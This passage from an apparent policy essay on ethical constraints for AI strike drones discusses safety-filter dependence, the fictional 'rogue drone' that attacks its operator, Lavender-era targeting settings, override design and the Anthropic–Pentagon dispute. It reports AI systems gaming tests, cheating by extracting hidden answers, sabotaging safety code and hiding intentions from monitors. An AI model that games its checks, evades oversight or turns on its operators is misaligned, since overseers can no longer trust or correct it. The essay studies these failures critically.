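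The researchers concluded that programs "sometimes" come to depend on the filter. The clearest case was two-dimensional docking with a filter that simulated the next moves to decide when to intervene. Programs trained with this filter docked in 92% of tests while it was on and in 34% after it was turned off. In the pendulum task, the success rate was 100% with or without the filter. Programs from the same set-up also behaved differently depending on the random numbers that started their training, so a developer who tested one good program could not assume that the next would behave the same.

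Penalising a program each time the filter intervened usually reduced its dependence on the filter. In three-dimensional docking, programs with this penalty succeeded 89% of the time with the filter and 92% without it. In two dimensions the penalty helped less, and success still fell from 73% to 46% when the filter was removed.

Results from another filter, which used a safe region calculated in advance, show why success is a poor measure on its own. The table gives the averages for two-dimensional docking after the researchers switched the filter off.

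| How the programs trained | Docked successfully | Time steps per attempt | Steps that broke a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 47% | 261 | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 68% | 759 | 1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 83% | 230 | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for triggering it | 89% | 703 | 1 |

The programs in the third row docked 85% of the time with the filter and 83% without it, so they seem to have learned the task well without becoming dependent on the filter. But with the filter off, they broke a speed limit during two-thirds of their steps. They also finished in a third of the time the penalised programs took. An engineer who compared only success and speed could easily prefer them to the programs in the last row, which docked slightly more often and almost never broke the limits.

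In one method that failed badly, the researchers recorded the filter's corrected action in the training data as if the program had chosen it. In the pendulum task, programs trained this way kept the pendulum within bounds for all 200 steps with the filter on, but for only 65 on average with it off. They never succeeded in the docking task from the table.

Hamilton and colleagues found that a well-designed reward was generally more important than the filter. A newer experiment, *Learning When to Act* (2026), supports keeping both. Its tests included a quadrotor, the four-rotor type common among small drones, which programs were trained to keep stable with as few control updates as possible. With the filter and its penalty disabled, a measure of how far the quadrotor strayed from its intended state tripled, from 2.33 to 6.99. The average time between updates also fell, from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds,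 so the program needed more updates as well. *Learning When to Act* concludes that the reward alone cannot replace the filter, but the filter and the penalty were removed together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

These studies used filters with exact information about position and speed, whereas a filter for strikes would have to rely on a recogniser's estimate of who is standing near a truck. The finding about dependence probably still applies to strike drones, because it comes from training with a safeguard that is always present. A reviewer should therefore ask for simulated tests of a strike drone with its filter switched off, which measure how often it takes actions the rules forbid as well as how many targets it destroys.

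### The "rogue drone" that never flew

The best-known story about a military drone gaming its objective is fictional. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain in May 2023. In PolitiFact's retelling, a drone was trained to treat destroying anti-aircraft missile sites as the preferred result, while a human gave final permission for each attack. When the operator refused permission, the drone attacked the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it attacked the tower that carried the operator's messages.

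News outlets first reported this as a real simulation. On 2 June the society added a correction, which Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes. In it, the colonel said that he "mis-spoke", that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such an experiment. The War Zone updated its early report, but many people had already shared the first version.

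A thought experiment can still expose a design fault. Suppose there are ten missile sites, each worth 10 points, and the operator refuses permission for four. A drone that obeys scores 60, while one that gets rid of the refusals scores 100. This can happen only if the simulator awards points for unauthorised strikes and the drone can fire without permission. If only authorised strikes earned points, the extra four would add nothing to the score. If the weapon stayed locked until a valid permission arrived, as it would under Arkin's default of not firing, destroying the tower would leave the drone with no permissions at all.

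The story also assumes that the drone can discover the connection between the operator and the refusals. A program that learns by trial and error would find it only if the simulator let the drone attack the operator and then stopped the refusals. Most simulators built to teach target selection would have no reason to include this. A planner based on a large language model might work out the connection from general knowledge, so the assumption is less far-fetched for such a planner than for a small flight controller.

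The repair in the story is realistic. The designers penalise the one bad result they have seen, and the program switches to another they have not listed. With a 50-point penalty for harming the operator, the first tactic scores 50, which is less than obeying would score. Attacking the tower carries no penalty, so it still scores 100. Adding a penalty for that would still leave any tactic the designers had not thought of unpenalised. Making permission a condition for both firing and scoring removes the reward for all of these tactics without anyone having to predict them.

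### Gaming in the language models of 2026

More capable programs still game their tests. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts.

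| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The same test results therefore support estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR does not consider any of them robust. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

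For a military buyer, the equivalent is a drone that scores well in trials by exploiting an error in the simulator. If the testers count those runs as successes, the faulty drone may look better than a competitor that performs the task as intended.

A model that learns to game one task may also misbehave elsewhere. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol both cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but this does not show that one caused the other.

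Two experiments from 2025 come closer to testing the cause. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained language models on more than a thousand examples of gaming harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to score well under a crude rule. The models then gamed new tasks, and the largest, GPT-4.1, also gave some harmful answers unrelated to scoring. The models learned gaming from the researchers' examples rather than discovering it themselves.

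In *Natural Emergent Misalignment*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by trial and error on real programming tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on unrelated measures, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct did not appear.

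That last result suggests that the spread depends on what the model has learned to associate with cheating. A language model is trained on many descriptions of dishonest people and may generalise from one kind of dishonesty to others. A small network that turns positions and speeds into steering commands has no such associations, so there is little reason to expect that learning to exploit a scoring error would also lead it to misreport its fuel level. The evidence is more relevant to drones that use language models to plan missions, as some of the research systems described earlier do.

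### What carries over to a strike drone

Dogfights and board games have a clear winner, and a program can practise them millions of times. A strike mission has no comparable score, since a destroyed vehicle may or may not have been worth attacking. Practice is also harder to arrange, because the simulator has to include civilians, and the designer has to guess how they behave. If the simulated civilians always stand in the open, training will not teach the program to be careful around buildings.

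A basic strike drone also has fewer ways than a language model to raise its score without doing the job. It can only steer, point its sensors and fire, whereas a language model can read files, write programs and send messages. But the drone's errors kill people, and some of the ways it could still game its score are serious. It could attack before a better view reduced its certainty about a target, or choose targets in places where sensors register few of the dead.

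The reasoning in the toy example applies to real systems more reliably than the results of any single experiment, because it assumes only that training picks the policy with the best measured result. How badly a real system would behave depends on how many policies the training can explore and how large the measurement errors are. No published test of a strike drone reports either figure.

A drone that keeps learning during a war would be riskier than one whose program is frozen before the flight. It would adjust itself using its own damage assessments, so it would learn as if any deaths its sensors missed had not happened. Freezing the program does not correct what it learned earlier, but it means the drone flies with the version that people tested.

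The docking study suggests penalising the program whenever it triggers the filter, which makes it less dependent on the filter. But the penalty teaches the program to avoid whatever the filter blocks, and when the filter's forecast is wrong, that is not the same as avoiding harm. METR raises a similar issue with language models. It credits OpenAI with not training its models against their written reasoning, because such training could pressure them to conceal their intentions from the people who monitor that reasoning.

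A sensible compromise is to train the drone against one forecast of civilian harm and use a separate one for the final check. The second forecast should use different data and, where possible, different sensors, so that training has not already steered the drone towards that forecast's mistakes. It would cost more to build and would block some strikes that the first forecast allows. A team judged on targets destroyed will be tempted to use the same forecast for both, and the drone would then appear to perform better in the team's own simulator.

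## How pressure for speed and volume changes the settings

During training, a program can find gaps in its rules by trial and error. Commanders who want more strikes can get them more directly by changing the numbers the rules depend on. The constraint layer then still works as designed, but the limits it checks each strike against no longer restrain much.

### Five settings that trade restraint for output

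The first four settings in the table are part of a governor like Arkin's. The fifth applies wherever people approve targets, before the flight or over a radio link.

| Setting | How a force loosens it | What it gains | What a count of strikes leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty threshold | Accepts 80% where it used to require 95% | More people and vehicles qualify as targets | How many of the additions are civilians |
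| Permitted civilian deaths | Raises the limit for each strike | Fewer strikes blocked because a family is nearby | The bystanders killed |
| Target importance | Gives minor targets a high necessity level | Looser casualty limits for more strikes | How little each extra target matters |
| Obligations to engage | Orders attacks on all vehicles in a zone, not just missile launchers | Fewer targets outside the orders | How many vehicles had no military use |
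| Human review | Cuts minutes to seconds | More approvals per reviewer | Mistakes that a longer look would have caught |

None of these changes requires new code. A lawyer who approved the software in March would find the same program running in June.

Lowering a threshold adds more civilians than the original error rate suggests, because the evidence against the newly marked people is weaker. Suppose a system marks 10,000 people who score at least 90 out of 100, and 10% of them are civilians. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds 5,000 people, 40% of whom are civilians. The list now contains 3,000 civilians, or 20% of the total, which is twice the rate found in the original test.

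The effects of loosened settings also multiply. If a lower threshold doubles the number of targets and a higher casualty limit triples the share of them that the force may attack, the force can carry out six times as many strikes. Each change may still seem modest to the officer responsible for it.

### Twenty seconds or ten minutes

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target clears 180 an hour. At ten minutes each, the same reviewer clears six.

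In twenty seconds, a reviewer can read a name and a score and perhaps hear whether a recorded voice is a man's. With ten minutes, the reviewer could also look into why the software gave that score, whether the suspect has since handed his phone to someone else, whether a relative shares his name, and who else lives in his house. Ten minutes is still too short to wait for new surveillance or resolve conflicting reports.

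Suppose 18 of 180 people marked as targets are misidentified men. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each person, checking only that the target is male, approves all 18 and finishes in an hour. A ten-minute review that caught half of these errors would still approve nine of the men, and reviewing all 180 people would take 30 hours.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The account of the 20-second review comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation of Israeli targeting in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They described Lavender, a system that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system learned from data on known members and looked for people with similar characteristics. Another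 system, the Gospel, marks buildings as targets.

Both systems recommend targets to people, and neither runs on a drone. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) points out that they are not autonomous weapons, because a human separately decides whether to attack. But officers had to choose a threshold and a casualty limit, as the operators of a governor would. According to the sources, all five kinds of setting became looser.

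The Israeli army first widened the range of people it would bomb at home. It had previously reserved such attacks for senior commanders, and an officer had to verify each man's role and whereabouts. After Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army extended the policy to every member of Hamas's military wing. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, far too many for officers to investigate each one as before.

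About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, the sources said, officers had to treat the system's output essentially as an order and did not have to examine the evidence behind it. A senior officer identified as B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each case, only to check that the target was a man.

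B. also said his unit lowered the threshold when no one scored high enough for an attack. "We were constantly being pressured: 'Bring us more targets,'" he said. At its peak the list held 37,000 people. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list included police and civil defence workers.

Two sources said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. It permitted more than 100 for some senior commanders. According to B., the limit for junior militants fell to five after about a week, which "made it really difficult for us to attack" because whole families were at home. The army then raised it again and, if he is right, did so because the limit was restricting attacks.

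Another source was responsible for the names in "Where's Daddy?", a system that alerted officers when a marked person entered his home. He once added about 1,200 people to it on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Saving money also made the strikes more destructive. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save its more expensive precision weapons for others. Arkin's table permits less civilian harm for less important targets, but by this account the army attacked the least important targets with the bombs most likely to bring down a whole house.

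The Gospel put similar pressure on review. A source quoted by Common Dreams said that staff had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza and could now create 100 in a day. "We are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate," the source said. The new rate is 730 times the old one, so unless the staff grew in proportion, each target received much less attention.

The journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported on both systems, told Democracy Now! (2023) that the army was producing targets faster than it could bomb them. In that situation, careful review need not reduce the number of strikes, because the army could discard every doubtful target and still keep all its aircraft busy. But staff judged by the number of targets would have reason to keep the doubtful ones.

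The IDF probably could have spent more time reviewing each name. One person would need 206 hours to review 37,000 names at 20 seconds each, and 6,167 hours at ten minutes each. The Times of Israel's *IDF says it's using AI to quickly identify and strike new Hamas* reports that hundreds of soldiers were working to produce targets early in the ground offensive. Three hundred people working ten-hour shifts could spend ten minutes on each name and finish in about two days. The full investigations that senior commanders used to receive would have taken far longer.

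### Wrong targets and permitted deaths

If 10% of the 37,000 people on the list were misidentified, that is about 3,700 people. With a sample of 300, the true number could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000 because of sampling error alone. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, also says that thousands may have been misidentified.

The 10% figure has more serious problems than chance error. The test reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which is a broader category than fighters who may lawfully be attacked. One source said the training data included civil defence workers, which would make the software more likely to flag people like them. The result also applied only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. However, not everyone on the list was attacked, so 3,700 is not an estimate of the number of people killed by mistake.

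The casualty limit can matter much more than the error rate. The table shows 100 hypothetical strikes, each killing the marked man and as many bystanders as the limit allows.

| Permitted bystander deaths per strike | Wrong men marked | Fighters killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90 | 10 |
| 5 | 10% | 90 | 510 |
| 15 | 10% | 90 | 1,510 |
| 15 | None | 100 | 1,500 |

Perfect identification would save ten civilians if the force replaced the ten mistaken strikes with correct ones, or 160 if it cancelled them. Reducing the limit on civilian deaths per strike from 15 to five would save 1,000. Real strikes often kill fewer people than the limit allows, so these figures do not estimate the toll in Gaza. But a developer who worked only on the recogniser would miss the larger reduction in deaths.

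### What the Israeli military denies

The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". The IDF also said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. The table lists the main claims beside the IDF's replies to The Guardian and +972 Magazine.

| Claim | Anonymous sources cited for it | Israeli military's position |
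|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four | No such kill list exists |
| An officer spent 20 seconds on each target | One | Analysts must verify every target independently |
| Officers lowered the threshold when targets ran short | One | It has no system that predicts who is a terrorist |
| The army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two | It weighs harm and advantage separately for each target |
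| Junior militants were attacked only with unguided bombs | Three | It chooses munitions on operational and humanitarian grounds, and most are precision-guided |

Some of these statements do not contradict each other. Directives can require an independent check while officers under pressure skip it.

The denial that any predictive system exists is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. In a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, the commander of the unit's AI centre said his staff ranked the results and set the threshold, though he stressed that people made the final decisions.

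The evidence that a scoring tool exists therefore comes partly from an Israeli officer's description. The claims about how officers used it during the war, including the lowered threshold and the 20-second check, still rest on anonymous testimony. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but could not document when or where the military used any of these systems. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that Israel's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy. It adds that nobody can fully verify the reports unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

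In the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says The New York Times later confirmed the limit of 20 civilians, which would make it one of the better-supported claims. The sources disagree about how long the bombing of junior militants lasted, possibly because they served in different units. One said it happened only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said the army did not approve automatic use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war.

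### The body count in Vietnam

Pressure to produce numbers corrupted targeting long before AI. In Vietnam, the US military under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Renic and Schwarz write in *Crimes of Dispassion* that this led to a mandate to kill as many suspected enemies as possible. Troops could treat anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy. An American medic called the result "a real incentivizing of death".

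The body count was a poor proxy because misidentifying civilians as fighters increased it. Suppose one unit kills 60 fighters and 40 civilians and reports 100 enemy dead. Another kills 70 fighters and five civilians and reports 75. The first unit scores higher, although it killed fewer fighters and eight times as many civilians.

A count of targets generated is an even weaker measure of military success, because it rises before the force has attacked anything. Early reports from Gaza gave a figure of 12,000 targets but differed on what it counted. Abraham wrote that the military's target division had created that many targets, while Ynet's *Seek and destroy* says the division's list led to strikes on that many. Neither report shows how many of the targets were militarily important.

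### Whether efficient killing erodes restraint

Renic and Schwarz argue that such failures are characteristic of systematic killing and that autonomous weapons would make them worse. Their argument draws on three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman identified in studies of mass violence.

Authorisation by a legitimate authority makes people readier to accept violence. Renic and Schwarz think software can acquire a similar authority because operators rarely understand its calculations and assume it is neutral. Routinisation divides the killing into small technical tasks, which leaves fewer moments when anyone asks whether it is right. Dehumanisation turns the person under attack into a category or a set of data and deprives the operator of the sense of making a moral choice.

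They do not equate autonomous weapons with the genocides they discuss. The American drone programme is a closer precedent. Its attacks were initially justified as aimed at confirmed, high-level terrorists, but it later killed many people of little military importance. Barack Obama said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is close to Arkin's case for machines. He added that "the machine did it coldly" and "that made it easier," which fits their argument too.

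But several of the Israeli sources also described a desire for revenge after 7 October. If they are right, angry people loosened the limits, and the system then applied the looser limits thousands of times. Arkin's proposal removes anger from the moment of the strike, but the people who set the limits can still act out of anger.

The historical cases do not establish how much the system itself contributed. Renic and Schwarz chose wars in which systematic killing went badly and did not compare them with less systematic ones. Governments also chose the policies, and an army can permit 20 civilian deaths per strike without any AI. In Gaza, AI probably added the ability to apply such a policy to tens of thousands of people. Less systematic methods also fail. Renic and Schwarz note that human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan.

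The three processes explain well why settings drift and why operators stop objecting. The article also concludes, more broadly, that these weapons can never meet an acceptable moral standard. That conclusion depends more on the dignity objection, which stricter settings would not resolve.

### The military case for speed

Speed can save a force's own soldiers. Ynet describes an Israeli strike in which a jet received precise coordinates and eliminated a target, and nearby ground troops were unharmed. The account relies on the military's version of events, but the reasoning is sound, because a missile crew that is about to fire on a platoon may kill its soldiers during a ten-minute review.

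That reasoning doesn't apply to a man at home with his family. +972 Magazine's sources said the army attacked many junior militants at home because they were easier to find there, and that no military activity was taking place in those houses. Some of the men may have been planning attacks, but an officer would usually have had more than 20 seconds to find out. A force could base the review time on how soon the target threatens someone, so that urgent cases don't set the standard for the rest.

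Another argument is that faster attacks shorten wars and so reduce the total number of deaths. A war that lasts 100 days with ten civilian deaths a day kills 1,000 civilians. A faster campaign that ends in 40 days kills fewer at 20 deaths a day (800), but more at 30 (1,200). The argument also depends on the extra strikes shortening the war, which is doubtful when they kill people who matter little to the fighting. B. thought the bombing made Israelis safer in the short term, but would make it easier for Hamas to recruit ten years later because it left families bereaved. The war was still going on almost nine months after it began, though slower targeting might have made it longer.

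The strongest argument for these tools is that better information can protect civilians. The IDF says its data tools make intelligence analysis more precise and less prone to error. One tool tracked more than a million mobile phones to show how many people had left each of 620 areas of Gaza. According to Human Rights Watch, officers said this helped them decide which actions and weapons to use in each area. A commander who learns that an area is still crowded can choose a smaller bomb or call off the attack.

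The same tool could also mislead him. Israel had cut power to Gaza, and fighting had damaged the phone network. If 200 of an area's 1,000 residents had stayed and half of them could not charge their phones, the map would show 90% of the population gone when the true figure was 80%. The missing data would make the area look emptier, and therefore safer to bomb, than it was. A cautious system would count a silent phone as a person who might still be there.

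Such corrections depend on staff who compare forecasts with what happened on the ground. The Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to help carry it out. In 2025, it moved to close the centre and the policy office that supported the plan. Cutting these staff makes it harder to find out how many people died because somebody loosened a setting.

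## Overrides, responsibility and control of the settings

A constraint layer restrains a drone only while the people in charge don't override or change the layer. Arkin designed the responsibility advisor so that anyone who sends the drone on a mission, or overrules the ethical governor during one, has to accept responsibility by name. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe the design and a partial prototype in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*.

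### What the operator accepts before a mission

In the prototype, the operator goes through five steps.

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, and the program checks that this person may run the mission.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The program shows each obligation in plain language, one at a time, and the operator confirms it. It also shows related cases from the news and the laws that applied to them.
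4. The operator reads and accepts any prohibitions that have changed since the training.
5. The operator types a name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the program passes the rules to the governor.

The obligations get the most attention because they authorise the drone to kill. The full design would also explain how the drone identifies combatants and show how ethicists had judged similar missions. It assigns responsibility to others too, including those who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code.

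A ticked box proves only that the operator clicked it. Someone who flies the same mission every day may soon tick the boxes without reading them, just as one Israeli officer came to approve each target in 20 seconds. Even a careful operator reads only a description of each rule, and that description can differ from the condition the drone tests, as it did for the museum.

In the group's feasibility test, an experimenter posed as a new user and tried to start two missions. For the cemetery mission, the advisor displayed a correct explanation that the operator had to attack enemy forces but not near cultural property. The other mission was based on a video in which an Apache helicopter crew shoots three men and is then told to kill the one who is only wounded. For that mission, the advisor displayed the rules on prisoners. The test showed that the right text appears on the screen. The group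 left it to later experiments to test whether operators who read it obey the law more often.

### Overriding the governor in either direction

An override can permit a strike the governor forbids or stop one it allows. Arkin and colleagues make it much harder to permit a forbidden strike than to stop an allowed one.

| | Permitting a forbidden strike | Stopping an allowed strike |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Two people with separate codes, ideally the operator and an immediate superior | The operator alone |
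| What they must read | Each prohibition the strike may break, with the reasons, ticked off one by one | The obligations they are setting aside, but this need not delay the stop |
| What happens afterwards | The system reports the override to military lawyers and, in one version, to international authorities | The design describes no report |

Arkin compared the second kind to "a big red button" in his interview with Communications of the ACM, and hoped that the message to lawyers would discourage illegal attacks. Even after two people had unlocked a forbidden strike, the system would warn of the violation once more before the operator could fire.

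The argument for an override that allows firing when the system would block it comes from Walzer, who thinks a leader may override the laws of war only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". Arkin and colleagues would leave that decision to humans, but they suggest it may be wiser to omit this override, so that the system can err only by not firing.

A more ordinary use of an override is to permit a lawful strike that a coded rule can block, such as one on snipers in a museum. The override then corrects the software without breaking the law. The log should record whether the commander claims to be correcting the software or breaking the law, because frequent corrections mean the rule needs rewriting.

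The second key adds little if both people want the strike. Suppose each would refuse nine out of ten unlawful requests. If they decide independently, one unlawful request in 100 succeeds. If the superior makes the request, only the operator can refuse, so at least one in ten succeeds, and probably more because the operator would have to defy them. A lawyer outside the unit would be a better second key-holder, though finding one takes time.

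The design also has a logical fault. It combines the governor's decision with the operator's override using "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The override therefore reverses the governor's current decision. Suppose the governor permits a strike on a truck and the operator uses the override to stop it. If an ambulance then pulls up and the governor withdraws permission while the override is still on, exactly one input is true and the formula unlocks the weapon.

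A complete system might catch this when it asks for the second key, but an engineer who copied only the formula would build a stop button that can fire. It is safer to keep the two commands separate:

`MayFire = (GovernorApproves OR TwoValidKeys) AND NOT Stop`

Here a stop command always takes priority. It still has to reach the drone, so an operator who loses the radio link can neither permit a strike nor stop one.

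The larger weakness is that the two keys are required only to override a prohibition in flight. A developer who adds a stored rule must take responsibility for it, and operators must acknowledge changes to the permanent rules in writing. Arkin and colleagues describe no second key for changing a number, such as the certainty threshold or the radius around a landmark. A commander who could not get approval for one strike beside a church could reduce the radius before the next flight. The governor would then allow every such strike, and the log would show no overrides. Changes to these numbers should also require two keys, and the log should record the old value, the new one and the reason.

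### Matthias's objection to the governor

The military force that benefits when the software refuses fewer attacks usually also owns the drone, writes its rules and chooses its settings. The philosopher Andreas Matthias thinks the name "governor" hides this conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants Watt's governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may break. A commander who wants to attack has a reason to hope that Arkin's ethical governor won't intervene. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, concludes that this conflict makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposes.

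Armed forces have their own reasons to obey the law, including the fear of war-crimes charges, so "impossible" is too strong. But the conflict helps predict where the restraint will be weakest, because a force will take the most care over errors that hurt its own side. Even the placeholder numbers in Arkin's ethical adaptor give a friendly casualty far more weight than a civilian one.

Matthias raises three other objections in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*. He thinks the design confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules, which have different properties. He argues that morality is more than correcting deviations from an approved action, because it also depends on conscience and dissent. He also warns that engineers would end up regulating the battlefield without public scrutiny or democratic control.

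Reisener and Lehr (2012), in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, interviewed Matthias about these points. He argued that rules of engagement make poor moral rules, citing two from the Kosovo conflict that appear in Arkin's book. One protects civilians and civilian objects. The other makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target when it flies over enemy territory, which Matthias reads as including airliners. Arkin's governor would hold fire if the drone recognised the airliner as civilian, because a prohibition always overrides an obligation. But the example shows that officers can approve orders that conflict, and a system that didn't put prohibitions first might shoot.

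Matthias's point about dissent is harder to answer. Some soldiers refused to fire on their fellow citizens during the Arab Spring, and he says a robot would not have refused. Arkin and colleagues want robots to refuse unlawful orders, but a robot can refuse only on grounds that its owners have programmed, and a government that planned to shoot protesters would leave out the rule against it. Human conscience is an unreliable safeguard, since many soldiers obey such orders too, but a government cannot remove it from a whole army by editing a file.

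Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that independent outsiders should build the moral software and that the public should be able to read its code. But publishing the exact rules would help an enemy exploit them. Inspectors with security clearance could check the code and settings without publishing either. That would meet part of his demand, though a government that picked its own inspectors would keep much of the control he wants to take from it.

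### One changed line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested how much work it takes to turn a protective robot into a harmful one. They used two small humanoid robots in an arena with two floor positions that served as buttons. One robot played a human who did not know which button was correct, while the other had the correct answer and an "ethical layer".

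About once a second, the layer predicted which button the "human" was approaching. It then considered five actions for its own robot: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up and scored each position:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the distance from the wrong button. A robot standing on the wrong button scores 0.08, and one a metre away scores almost 1. The layer chose the action with the highest score if the gap between the best and worst scores was large enough. The researchers then changed the one line that determined whose score counted.

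| Version | Score it maximised | When the "human" headed for the wrong button | When the "human" headed for the correct button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's | Pointed to the correct button | Did not interfere |
| Competitive | Its own | Went to the correct button itself | Went to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | The human's, multiplied by −1 | Did nothing | Pointed to the wrong button |

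The published traces show only three repetitions of each situation, and the "human" always obeyed when the other robot pointed. These limits hardly weaken the result, because it is about the code. A robot that can predict what will hurt a person in order to prevent it already has most of what it needs to cause the harm.

Arkin's governor is less exposed to this kind of change because it can only allow or block strikes. If its decisions were reversed, it would let forbidden strikes through, but only those the behavioural controller proposed. The recognition software is easier to misuse because a program that finds ambulances to spare them could also find them for someone who wanted to attack them.

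Making the aggressive robot takes a programmer who wants to do harm. The competitive robot is closer to what pressure for efficiency would produce, because its programmer only has to leave the other party's outcome out of the score. An engineer who deleted the harm term from a drone's objective to speed up its attacks would make the same change.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider having each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails. They doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and they call for legislation. A drone out of radio contact could not reach the server, but it could check a digital signature on its settings before takeoff. The check would reveal a change made by someone without the signing key. This protects against a local commander who edits a file, but not against the government that holds the key.

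### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that sells AI to an armed force can also set limits. It does not share a commander's interest in more strikes, though it wants to keep the customer. In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, went to court over such limits.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the history of the dispute from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass spying on Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused two days later, and on 3 March he formally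 declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

The department argues that people could die if a model refuses a request during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, complained that the company forbids battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans would go well beyond the two the court described.

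Anthropic argues that the department punished it for refusing a contract term and for speaking publicly about AI safety. Its lawyers say the ruling against it gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). They also say the secretary skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires.

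Hegseth based the designation on two separate laws, and each side has won once in court. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation under one of them. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that she called it unlawful retaliation. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the different outcomes to the laws' wording, since the first concerns risks from an "adversary" and the second concerns risks from "any person".

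Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation under the second law remains in force for now.

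The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court still found a supply chain risk, partly because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, and it did not require hostile intent. If that reasoning stands, the department might also treat a drone as a supply chain risk when its maker has locked the governor so that officers cannot loosen it.

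### Contractual and technical limits

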